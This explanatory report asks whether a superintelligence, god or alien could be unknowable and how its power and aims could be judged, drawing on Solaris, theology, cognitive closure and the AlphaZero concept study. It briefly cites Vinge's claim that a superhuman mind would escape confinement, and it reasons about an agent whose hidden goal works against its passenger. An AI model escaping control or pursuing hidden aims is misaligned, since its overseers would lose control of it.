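# Whether a powerful entity could be unknowable to humans, and how its power and aims could be assessed

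## What it would mean for an entity to be unknowable

An unknowable entity, as philosophers, theologians and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) discuss it, is a being or system whose nature human minds cannot grasp. The oldest candidate is a god. Others are an alien civilisation, someone running our universe as a simulation, and an artificial superintelligence, meaning a machine that outthinks people at almost everything. If such an entity existed and had great power, people would badly want to know how much power it had and what it aimed to do with it. Whether calling it unknowable rules out an answer depends on what the word means. This report calls the being or system being assessed the entity, and the person or group trying to assess it the observer. An observer can fail to know several different things.

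### The ocean of Solaris

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem built his 1961 novel *Solaris* around such a failure. The planet Solaris circles two suns in an orbit that should be unstable, but the ocean of living jelly covering nearly all of it seems to hold it on course. The ocean forms gigantic structures, which scientists name mimoids and symmetriads, and these later collapse. After the crew of a research station bombard the ocean with X-rays, it reaches into their memories and produces living copies of people they would rather forget, including Harey, the dead lover of the psychologist Kris Kelvin. These visitors return even after the crew shoot them into space.

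In his short 2002 essay *Lem at Amazon*, Lem explained that he wanted an encounter with something that exists, "in a mighty manner perhaps", and that nobody can reduce to human ideas. The scientists in his novel *Solaris* have studied the ocean for more than a hundred years and failed to understand it. But an observer may want to know what an entity is, what it can do, what it will do next, or what it wants, and the scientists fare differently on each question.

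The scientists in Stanislaw Lem's *Solaris* make no progress in working out what the ocean is. Their library holds meticulous mathematical descriptions of its structures, but by Lem's account they understand none of them. Geier (1992) points out in *Stanislaw Lem's Fantastic Ocean* that they call it an ocean, a brain, a jelly or a protoplasmic machine, although everyone knows it is none of these.

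People can know some of what an entity can do without understanding the entity itself. In Stanisław Lem's *Solaris*, the ocean makes a walking, talking woman out of one man's guilty memory, and the people aboard the station can be sure of this without a theory of the ocean.

Prediction mostly fails, and experiments can't be replicated, because the same stimulus never produces the same reaction twice. But the scientists do know some broad regularities. One of their catalogues records that the fluid moves aside for foreign bodies and does not attack them, so only careless people die in it. The crew also learn that a visitor they get rid of will return.

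Humans also don't know what the ocean wants. Geier retells a scene in which a girl of about fourteen, on a school visit to a Solaris institute, asks what the whole thing is for, and none of the scientists can answer. A character on the station later suggests that the ocean may understand humans no better. It may have copied their memories without knowing what those memories mean to them, just as a human engineer might learn the structure and materials of a symmetriad, build one and throw it into the sea without knowing its purpose.

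The same mixtures of knowledge and ignorance are common in ordinary life. People cooked with fire long before anyone knew what fire was. A novice playing a grandmaster knows that her opponent wants to win but cannot guess the next move. A commuter may know to the minute when a stranger will board the train but have no idea why he travels. Someone who knows an agent's abilities and aims can often predict much of its conduct, but being unable to answer one question about an agent does not necessarily mean being unable to answer the others. A claim that an entity is unknowable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which question is meant.

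Lem stipulated the strangeness of the ocean in his novel *Solaris*. He wrote that he set out to remove anything that might let a reader treat it as a person. The novel therefore establishes only that one can describe, without contradiction, an entity with obvious powers and hidden aims. Even that description depends on human words. Geier traces much of it to the dictionary senses of "plasma" (the substance of cells, the fluid of blood, ionised gas), and he quotes Lem's view that a fictional world completely sealed off from ours would mean nothing to anyone.

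Geier also argues that the ocean's purpose *must* escape the scientists. Drawing on the psychologist Klaus Holzkamp, he holds that things have meaning for people because human work has put human purposes into them, and no human work went into the ocean. This argument seems too broad, because no human work goes into a beaver's dam either, yet naturalists can explain what it is for. The ocean may be harder to understand than a beaver, but its lack of human origins cannot be the only reason.

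A further difficulty with a blanket claim of unknowability is that anyone who shows that a thing is beyond understanding has already learned a fair amount about it. In the novel, the self-taught physicist Grattenstrom concludes that communication is impossible, and Rieger observes that he reaches this conclusion by scientific method.

### Where the question came from

Theologians were the first to consider whether an entity could be unknowable. Jewish, Christian and Islamic thought all include the doctrine that God exceeds human understanding, usually together with the belief that everyone can see God's works. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides held that people can say what God does, but can describe what God is only by saying what God is not. By the same distinction, people could know what a powerful entity does without knowing what it is.

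In *Superior Beings* (2007; first edition 1983), the American political scientist Steven Brams imagined an omniscient, omnipotent, immortal and incomprehensible being, and asked how it would act differently from us and whether we could know the difference. He did not think anyone could test for God scientifically, because the supernatural by definition cannot be measured. He used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and found that in a significant number of his games the superior being does no better than an ordinary player in the same position.

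Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, ran into the problem while trying to write a story. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that in 1962, as a high-school senior, he plotted a tale about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. He first wrote the part about an experimental chimpanzee, which the magazine *Analog* published as *Bookworm, Run!* (1966), and planned to follow it with the "important story", which had a human hero. When he later tried something of the kind, *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

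Campbell's reasoning was presumably that an author can't tell a story from inside a mind far cleverer than his own, because he would have to think that mind's thoughts, and if he could do that, the mind would not be far cleverer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the field's writers in general had come to face the same problem. Those who honestly tried to extrapolate technology felt "an opaque wall across the future" at the point where greater-than-human intelligence arrives and the old models stop working.

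In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge uses a comparison to explain how a superintelligence could be unknowable to people. Mark Twain, brought forward to the twenty-first century, would catch up in a day or two, but nobody could explain our world to a goldfish. Twain would need only information, which the goldfish has no means of taking in. The comparison assumes the point at issue, that people would be like the goldfish rather than like Twain when faced with a superintelligence.

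Vinge makes a related distinction between "weakly superhuman" minds, which are human-equivalent but run much faster, and "strongly superhuman" minds, which differ in kind. He admits that it is hard to say how they differ, and asks by analogy whether a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level, played at high speed, would add up to any human insight. If he is right, extra time might let an observer follow a weakly superhuman mind but would be of little use with a strongly superhuman one.

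He also concedes in the interview that people who had amplified their own minds along the way could understand the world after superintelligence, though it would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me". Unknowability is therefore a relation between an entity and a particular observer, so an entity that is unknowable to one observer may be knowable to another.

Vinge's 1993 essay nonetheless contains confident claims about minds whose story he could not write. He argued that humans could not confine even a weakly superhuman mind, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would work out an escape over some years of its own time. This is a claim about what the entity can do, and he makes it without describing how the escape would happen. Observers can argue for or against it even if no novelist could supply the entity's thoughts.

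### Capability, bounds and observational equivalence

An entity's capability is what it could do if it tried, not what it chooses to do. A neighbour who never sings may have a fine voice. Some of the scientists in Lem's *Solaris* overlook this distinction. They assume that a thinking ocean would want to talk, so when the ocean ignores every attempt at contact, they conclude that it must be mindless or dying. The ocean later creates the visitors, human figures drawn from the crew's memories, which shows that it could do more than these scientists had inferred from its silence.

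Observers seldom learn exactly what an entity can do, and usually have to settle for a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the least the entity could be capable of, given the evidence, and the upper bound is the most. For example, someone who sees a woman carry a forty-kilo sack upstairs knows that she can lift at least forty kilos. If her van has two seats, she can drive home with at most one passenger. This upper bound comes from a fact about the van, and an observer could not have established it just by watching her drive alone, however often.

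Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations, so that no observation can favour either. A clock that stopped at noon and a clock that keeps time look the same to somebody who only ever glances up at noon. Probability theory makes the point exact. After an observation E, the odds on hypothesis A against hypothesis B are

odds after = odds before × P(E given A) / P(E given B),

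where P(E given A) is the probability of seeing E if A is true. For equivalent hypotheses the fraction is always 1. An observer who began at three to one in favour of A is still at three to one after a thousand observations, and whatever reason she had for preferring A, such as its simplicity, is the only reason she will ever have.

Equivalence can be temporary, as with the two clocks, which an observer can tell apart by checking them at one o'clock. It can also last as long as the observer has no other way of looking. The Solaris scientists are in roughly this position with the signals they record from the ocean, which might be data about its state of agitation, impulses from some formation thousands of miles away, eternal truths or works of art. Geier reports that the experiments support none of these hypotheses. "It cannot speak" and "it does not care to speak" are also equivalent as long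 as the observer has only silence to go on.

### Programs, halting and complexity

Some of the most rigorous arguments about minds beyond ours treat the mind as a computer program. A program is a finite list of instructions, exact enough for a machine to follow without judgement. It takes input, works on it, and may or may not finish. Since a program is text, it can take another program, or even itself, as input.

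An observer can fully understand a program's instructions without knowing what it will do. The halting problem is the task of telling, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If the observer runs the program and it stops, she knows the answer, but while it is still running she cannot tell whether it is slow or endless. Reading the instructions may not help either. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from four upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. A beginner could write it in a few lines and understand every one of them. Christian Goldbach raised the underlying question in a letter of 1742, and for more than two centuries afterwards no mathematician could say whether the program would stop.

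No general method can determine whether any given program will stop or run for ever on a given input, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. If somebody had a checker, a program that always answered this question correctly, she could use it to write a contrary program. The contrary program would take a program's text, run the checker to find out what that program would do with its own text as input, and do the opposite. It would loop for ever if the checker reported "stops", and stop if the checker reported "runs for ever". When the contrary program was given its own text, the checker's report about it would be false, so a checker that is always right cannot exist. Computer scientists call this question, the halting problem, undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly for every program.

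The theorem shows only that no single method works for all programs. It does not identify any particular program as unknowable, and for a great many programs it is obvious whether they will end. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will end.

In this branch of mathematics, the complexity of a program is the length of the shortest program that does the same job. A program that prints "ab" half a million times can be very short, because it needs little more than "ab" and an instruction to repeat it. A program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain nearly the whole list. The choice of programming language changes these lengths, but for any two languages the difference never exceeds a fixed amount.

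Complexity in this sense is a poor guide to capability. The list of coin tosses is enormously complex but can't do anything interesting. A chess program that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game would fit on a few pages, and it would never make a mistake if it ran on a fast enough machine, though nobody could build one.

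## Whether human understanding has limits that another mind could exceed

Philosophers have long suspected that it is self-refuting to claim that people can know nothing at all about a god or a superintelligence. In *The Problem*, the opening part of *Warranted Christian Belief*, Alvin Plantinga (2000) raises this objection against theologians who hold that human concepts cannot apply to God. If a theologian who says this asserts nothing, there is nothing to discuss. If she asserts something, she has singled out a being and attributed to it the property of lying beyond human concepts. She has a concept of that property, so at least one human concept applies to the being, and her claim is false.

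The objection is harder to escape when the speaker says anything else about the being. The theologians Plantinga discusses call God infinite and transcendent, so they must think these two concepts apply to him. Someone who warns of an unknowable entity with immense power likewise claims to know that it has immense power.

John Hick, a British philosopher who thought that the world's religions all respond to one indescribable reality, narrowed the claim by allowing that some concepts apply to this reality. These include formal concepts, such as being identical with itself or being something people can refer to, and negative concepts. Plantinga, in *The Real*, thinks Hick could hardly do otherwise, since anything that is not a tricycle is a non-tricycle. But he grants that such a being might also have positive properties that people have no concept of. Gäb, in *Languages of ineffability*, doubts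 that Hick can count "ineffable" as a merely formal concept, because Hick uses the word to distinguish this reality from everything else.

It is also unclear how anyone could find out that a thing is unthinkable. Plantinga points out in *Arguments or Reasons?* that an argument for this conclusion needs a premise about the thing, and anyone who understands the premise is already thinking about the thing.

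Defenders of divine ineffability have an answer to the charge that "God is ineffable" contradicts itself. Jonathan Jacobs (2015), in *The Ineffable, Inconceivable, and Incomprehensible God*, distinguishes fundamental truths, which follow reality's own structure, from truths that impose the speaker's structure. Yadav (2016), in *Mystical Experience and the Apophatic Attitude*, explains the difference with a box that is half black and half white. Speakers of another language might divide the box along its diagonal and have words only for the two triangles, "blite" for the mostly white one and "whack" for the mostly black one. The box makes it true that half of it is blite, but their words don't match where the colours divide. Jacobs thinks that everything people truly say about God's inner nature is like this. On his view, "God is ineffable" is also a non-fundamental truth, which removes the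 contradiction.

Gäb objects that if there are no fundamental truths about God, then God is not part of reality at its most basic level, which sounds like atheism. Jacobs replies that God is what makes the non-fundamental truths true. Gäb answers that God's existence would then be a fundamental truth. A defender might save a reduced form of the view by saying that existing is not part of what God is like.

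Jacobs's proposal matters to an observer assessing a powerful entity mostly because it still allows truths about how God is related to the world. Like Maimonides, Jacobs therefore lets people say what such a being does.

### The case for cognitive closure

A more modest claim is that people can say many true things about an entity but cannot form some of the concepts they would need to understand it. The British philosopher Colin McGinn called this condition cognitive closure and defined it in 1989. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes his definition, under which a type of mind is closed to a property when its "concept-forming procedures" can never extend to a grasp of that property, and closed to a theory when they can never extend to an understanding of it.

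According to Vlerick and Boudry, the definition requires that the obstacle lie in the mind itself, not in its situation. The edge of the visible universe is not such an obstacle, because an alien of any intelligence could not see past it from Earth either. The obstacle must also block access completely and in principle, so a shortage of time or money does not count. Because the definition is about types of mind, it leaves room for another mind that could understand what ours cannot.

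The argument for closure starts from a premise few people would dispute, that a human mind is a finite system with a definite structure. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that the structure of any finite mind restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (quoted in Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, *The end of science?*, 2020). He dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as incoherent.

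Fodor's premise is a stronger claim than it seems. A system's structure always restricts how it represents things, but that doesn't obviously prevent it from representing any particular subject. For example, writers have used the same small set of letters to write about theology, cookery and quantum physics. Fodor's argument also applies to every finite mind, including a superintelligence. If he is right, a superintelligence would have blind spots too, and some of them might be things that people find easy to understand. Showing that it could understand everything humans can, and more, would require a further premise.

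Biology gives a reason to expect gaps in human understanding in particular. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection would not have produced brains able to comprehend the whole universe, because our ancestors had no use for them. The linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism that human cognition has limits. He believes that people do science with a specific mental faculty, and he divides what they do not know into problems, which this faculty could solve, and mysteries, which it never could.

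The best evidence that another mind could exceed human understanding comes from comparing humans with dogs. No amount of teaching will get a dog to understand prime numbers, and the dog is presumably unaware that it is missing anything. Since dogs cannot understand something that humans find elementary, it would be odd if no other mind could understand things that humans cannot.

But people, unlike dogs, can write things down, invent notations and ask about what they do not understand, and this difference may matter. Boudry and colleagues compare other animals to an adding machine and humans to a computer. A larger adding machine still only adds, while a computer can run any program that fits in its memory. If human thought crossed a similar threshold, we cannot infer limits on human understanding from the limits of dogs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett adds that anyone who asks a supposedly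 unanswerable question has already begun to investigate it. But being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to answer it, and if there were questions humans could not even conceive of, they would have no sign that they were missing them.

Even if the argument succeeds and some truths are beyond us, it does not identify them. McGinn's list includes consciousness, the self and free will. In his view, people understand a thing by taking it apart and finding laws for how the parts combine, and consciousness cannot be understood this way. Boudry and colleagues call the idea speculative and point out that to propose it, McGinn must know something about consciousness, something about the human mind, and why the mind is unsuited to understanding consciousness. Anyone who claims that people cannot understand a superintelligence needs the same kind of knowledge about the superintelligence.

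### Having a theory and grasping it

Boudry and colleagues mainly object that believers in closure conflate two abilities: representational access, which is being able to build an accurate theory of something, and imaginative understanding, which is grasping a theory intuitively. Either can occur without the other. As Vlerick and Boudry point out, a student can grasp Ptolemy's astronomy perfectly although it wrongly puts the Earth at the centre. McGinn's evidence for closure is mostly his own bewilderment. He writes that his "head spins in theoretical disarray" when he thinks about how brains produce consciousness. That may show that he lacks imaginative understanding, but it is weak evidence that nobody could find an accurate theory.

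People can work out facts about an object they probably can't picture. One example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of the cube, which is formed by moving a cube the length of one edge in a direction at right angles to all of the cube's edges. The cube has 8 corners, so its starting and finishing positions supply 16. Each position has 12 edges, and each of the 8 corners traces a new edge as it moves, which makes 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Each position has 6 square faces, and each of the 12 edges sweeps out another, which makes 6 + 6 + 12 = 24 faces. By Pythagoras's theorem, the longest diagonal of a tesseract with edges of length 1 is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

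Quantum mechanics is a harder case because it describes the actual world. The theory assigns an amplitude, a number that may be negative or complex, to each way an event can happen. A physicist adds the amplitudes and squares the size of the total to get the event's probability. Suppose a particle of light can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2. If an experimenter blocks either route, the particle arrives with probability (1/2)² = 1/4. If both are open, the probability is (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0, so opening a second route stops the particle from arriving. This result doesn't fit any everyday picture of a thing that goes one way or the other. The physicist Richard Feynman remarked that "nobody understands quantum mechanics", although a student can do this sum in a minute and laboratories have confirmed such predictions many times.

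Physicists become less baffled with experience. Boudry and colleagues describe how a beginner has to trust the calculation, while an expert often senses that an answer is wrong before she can say why. Experts develop this intuition through metaphors, chiefly that of waves, and use one metaphor to correct the faults of another. From this, Boudry and colleagues infer that the limits of understanding are probably soft, meaning that progress may take more and more effort without ever becoming impossible.

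They also think the limits of an unaided brain are irrelevant. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that creatures adapted to slow, middle-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since, but writing, mathematics, instruments and scientific institutions have let people understand curved space-time. Probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that took a huge collaboration to detect, but together the physicists do.

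These examples show that people can have an accurate theory without an intuitive grasp of it, but not that people can always find the theory. They include only things humans have managed to describe, so they could not include a subject closed to human minds. Boudry and colleagues demand that their opponents prove that no possible combination of tools would help with an alleged mystery. Nobody could prove that, because nobody can know what tools will exist in the future, so the lack of proof leaves the question open. Boudry and colleagues accept this, and allow that human inquiry may one day come to a stop.

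### Deutsch's universality argument

David Deutsch, a British physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that any mind can.

Deutsch's argument begins with Turing, who showed that a single machine, given the right program and enough memory and time, can do whatever any other computing machine can do. Deutsch holds that the laws of physics allow such a machine to simulate any physical system as accurately as one likes. A brain is a physical system, and so is whatever an alien or a superintelligence thinks with, so the machine could simulate them all. People can also carry out any program by hand, one step at a time. By this argument, no other mind can perform a kind of computation that people can't. It can only have more speed and memory, which people can also gain by building computers.

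Deutsch separately claims that people can keep inventing and criticising explanations without limit, and that no other mind could reach a higher form of explanation. He regards the idea that only superior beings could explain the world as an appeal to the supernatural.

The qualification about memory and time matters a great deal. A person who performs one step a second would need nearly 32 years to repeat one second of work by a machine that performs a billion steps a second. If the machine performed a billion billion steps a second, she would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. She could build a computer to take the steps for her, but then she would have its output without having done the thinking. Deutsch could answer that she needs only the explanation, which may be short even if the search for it was long. That is often true in science, but nothing guarantees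 that every explanation is short enough to follow in a human lifetime.

Unlimited patience would not be enough either, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a closed room, following English instructions for handling Chinese characters. People outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Philosophers still argue about what this shows about machines, but it is harder to deny that the man himself lacks understanding. Similarly, someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand could write out all its thoughts without understanding any of them.

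The theorem that computation is universal does not establish that explanation is universal, and no other theorem does. An opponent can accept everything Deutsch says about computers and still hold that human brains run one kind of program, that another kind would form concepts ours cannot, and that a person could acquire those concepts only by becoming a different kind of mind. Vinge allowed for something close to this in his remark about people who had amplified their own minds. But Deutsch's argument does limit what such an opponent can claim, because if the superior mind is a computer, the impossibility results that mathematicians have proved for programs apply to it as much as to us.

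### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

In chess, researchers have tested whether people can learn the concepts of a stronger, nonhuman player. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could still identify many familiar human concepts in its internal workings. Playing the same game by the same rules as humans helped AlphaZero arrive at these concepts.

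Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went after the concepts that humans lack. They published the journal version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero's neural network turns every position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another such list, v, and found it by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rated lower. They looked for the v with the smallest total size, ignoring signs, that satisfied

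v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for the preferred and the inferior line, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A concept of this kind is roughly something that the better plan has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced far too many candidates. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded the concepts that patterns from human grandmasters' games could account for as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left about seventeen of every thousand original candidates.

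Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the human test. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, 13 in all. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, then tried new ones that drew on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
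|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster immediately put his bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which tempts Black to chase it with a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, so a later sacrifice of White's queen now works. The grandmaster called the move "clever". He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The teaching apparently failed for another concept, the idea that space on the board matters more than captured pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before that lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards.

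All four players improved, but that is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. Their own counts suggest more uncertainty. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two, with a net gain of eleven puzzles. If the thirteen concepts are treated as separate trials, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for any results that fit these counts, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero.

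The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on randomly chosen positions, and it improved less from those. They ran no such check on the grandmasters, who may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues admit this possibility, although they think it is less likely with players at this level, who already look for unobvious ideas. But the strict scoring may have missed some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

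The screening also limits what we can learn from the experiment about cognitive closure. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another program had learned, so their success is little evidence that humans could learn the great majority, which the researchers had discarded. If AlphaZero has concepts that no human could acquire, the screening probably discarded some of them.

What the grandmasters learned is also hard to classify. Nobody gave them names or descriptions for the concepts, and the researchers concede that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. The grandmasters seem to have picked up some feel for AlphaZero's concepts without a theory of them, whereas people have a theory of the tesseract but no feel for it. If the grandmasters' gains are real, the best human players could begin to learn at least some ideas they had never formed themselves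 from a handful of examples.

### The sense of "unknowable" that survives

An entity may well be unknowable in the limited sense that it works on principles an observer cannot turn into a theory with the time and tools she has, or that she can write down and use without grasping them. It is an open question whether any of these principles would stay out of reach forever. Fodor and Chomsky offer no way to tell a permanent limit from slow progress, and Deutsch has not ruled out a permanent limit. The difference hardly matters to an observer who has to make a decision within a year, because slow progress could also leave her without an understanding of the principles by then.

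Closure of either sort applies to a particular property or theory, so an observer who is closed to an entity's inner workings can still know what it has done. Chess players knew how strong AlphaZero was years before anyone tried to extract its concepts, because they had the results of its games and the rules of chess settle what counts as winning. An observer would be much worse off with a strongly uncontainable entity, whose winning strategies she would not recognise as winning even if somebody showed them to her beforehand.

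## Predicting what a smarter agent will achieve without predicting its moves

Chess players who were sure that AlphaZero would beat them still didn't know where it would move next, and a short argument suggests that they couldn't have known. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could make those moves herself and play at least as well. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital named after the writer Vernor Vinge, the same is true in any field too complicated for perfect play.

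### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argued by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict a system's specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he allows that they may do better than chance. An observer who foresaw 999 of every 1,000 decisions would not contradict him. The proof also gives no way to estimate how many decisions an observer would miss, or whether those would be the important ones.

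A person who can predict a better decision may still not adopt it, although in chess, where moving a piece takes no skill, predicting a good move seems to be enough to play it. A commenter on *more on predicting agents*, an online essay that treats intelligence partly as the ability to predict others, imagines that Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours independence. Each knows what the other will do, and each thinks their own way is better. If Bob is right, Alice will keep doing worse than him even though she can predict him perfectly. She could use her predictions to do as well as he does only if she recognised that his decisions were better.

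A person who can produce the same decisions as a smarter agent isn't necessarily as smart as that agent, because she may get the decisions from something other than her own judgement. A commenter on the Arbital entry asks whether people could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. In principle they could, and a copy of the program on a similar computer would do it far faster. But they would be no better at chess afterwards, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't learn Chinese. The Arbital entry allows for this by ruling out machine aid. The engineers who build an AI system have copies of it to run, whereas nobody has a copy of a god or an alien civilisation.

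The contradiction at the end of the proof depends on what "smarter" covers. If a superintelligence playing chess has only one legal way out of check, a beginner can predict its move, even if it is smarter than any person overall. The proof therefore applies only to fields in which the superintelligence makes better decisions than the person predicting it.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, another online essay, calls the earlier arguments brief and rather informal, and rebuilds the proof around agents' models of the world. An agent needs a good model of its surroundings to act well, and a more intelligent agent has a better one. To predict the more intelligent agent, a less intelligent one would have to capture that better model with a worse one, which the essay treats as a contradiction. The essay finds it conceivable but implausible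 that a less intelligent predictor could compensate by being faster or using simpler methods, because smarter agents have also been under pressure to become fast and simple, and artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

A worse model can still be good enough. In an example from *more on predicting agents*, an agent's action is a polynomial function of its situation, and the predictor can only represent polynomials up to a certain degree. Suppose the agent's action in situation x is x² and the predictor can only use straight lines. A line meets this curve at no more than two points, so she will be exactly right for at most two values of x. Yet for every x between 0 and 1, the line x − 1/8 is within 1/8 of the truth. If she can tolerate errors of that size, she doesn't need to predict the agent exactly in this range.

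### Deep Blue and the random player

Being hard to predict is not a sign of intelligence. Another comment on the same essay points out that nothing is harder to predict than a true random number generator, which is not intelligent. With a smarter agent, however, an observer can be unsure of its next move but fairly sure of the outcome it will bring about. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty.

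White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. Suppose an observer has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, so she gives each a probability of 5%, and a second player always picks its moves at random using her probabilities. If she gives all legal moves equal odds on every later turn too, she will find Deep Blue and the random player equally unpredictable throughout the game. But she should still expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose.

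A game with a single decision shows how both beliefs can be reasonable. Let one of the 20 moves win and the other 19 lose, and suppose that Deep Blue knows which one wins but the observer doesn't. From her point of view the winning move could equally be any of the 20, so she again gives each a 5% chance of being Deep Blue's choice. Even so, she is certain that Deep Blue will win, while the random player has only a 1 in 20 chance. If the game required three such decisions in a row, the random player's chance would be

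(1/20)³ = 1/8,000,

and Deep Blue would still be certain to win.

Her odds on the moves leave out the fact that Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good, while the random player's does not. If she could calculate which move was good, she would be certain that Deep Blue would play it. She can be sure of the result and unsure of the move only because she can't follow the consequences of each move to the end of the game.

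This also means she can't tell the players apart by watching moves she can't judge. To her, each move is equally likely from either player, so by the odds formula "this is Deep Blue" and "this is the random player" are observationally equivalent until she sees a result. A win in the one-decision game would multiply the odds in favour of Deep Blue by 1 ÷ (1/20), or 20.

Most observers do have some opinion about which moves are good, so some moves surprise them. Suppose the observer thinks a strong player would have a 60% chance of winning after an ordinary move, but notices that the player could give up its queen instead. She thinks there is a 98% chance that this is a blunder, which would leave a strong player with a 5% chance of winning, and a 2% chance that it is brilliant, which would leave it with a 95% chance. If Deep Blue can tell which it is, it will give up the queen only when doing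 so is brilliant, so she expects this 2% of the time. The random player, which picks its moves according to her probabilities, will also give up its queen 2% of the time, but regardless of whether the move is good.

| Chance that a strong player would win from the position | If Deep Blue is playing | If the random player is playing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 60.7% | 58.9% |
| After the ordinary move | 60% | 60% |
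| After giving up the queen | 95% | 6.8% |

The surprise should raise her estimate of Deep Blue's position because Deep Blue rejected a move she already thought was good, which it would not have done without finding a better one. The random player never compared the moves, so its surprising move is still probably the blunder she took it for.

The example assumes that she has judged the ordinary move correctly. If Deep Blue has seen that the ordinary move loses, the odd move may be the least bad option left, so the surprise is a sign of trouble. The Go program AlphaGo made both kinds of surprising move in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes its Move 37 as defying centuries of conventional wisdom and opening up new strategies for human players. AlphaGo won that game. Two games later, it answered a clever move by Lee with several strange moves that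 turned out to be mistakes, and it lost.

### What the observer needs to know

Observers can test the belief that one player is stronger than another even if they can't predict either player's moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would predict the same move from either of them. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he predicts that the game will end in one of the enormous number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

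His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict where the car will end up, and his prediction would be the same if the friend lived in a different part of town. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

Of these, the goal is usually the hardest to establish for a powerful entity. In chess the rules say what counts as winning, and a player in a serious match can be presumed to want to win. If the passenger is only 90% sure that his friend wants him to catch the flight, and 99% sure that the friend could get him there, his confidence in arriving should be

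0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, or about 89%,

assuming that a friend with other plans would take him somewhere else. However good a driver the friend is, this figure can't rise above 90%. If the friend secretly wants him to miss the flight, greater skill makes it more likely that he will.

Some commenters on the essay doubt that predicting an outcome without the steps has much to do with intelligence. One points out that people can't calculate a pinball's path but know that it will end up in the hole, and asks whether gravity is a genius. Another replies that the probabilities of every bounce would alone be enough to work out that the ball would reach the bottom. The odds on each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to show that he will win, for the same reason that they don't distinguish Deep Blue from the random player. The response to obstacles also matters, since a ball stops at a barrier, whereas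 a driver who finds a road closed will take another route.

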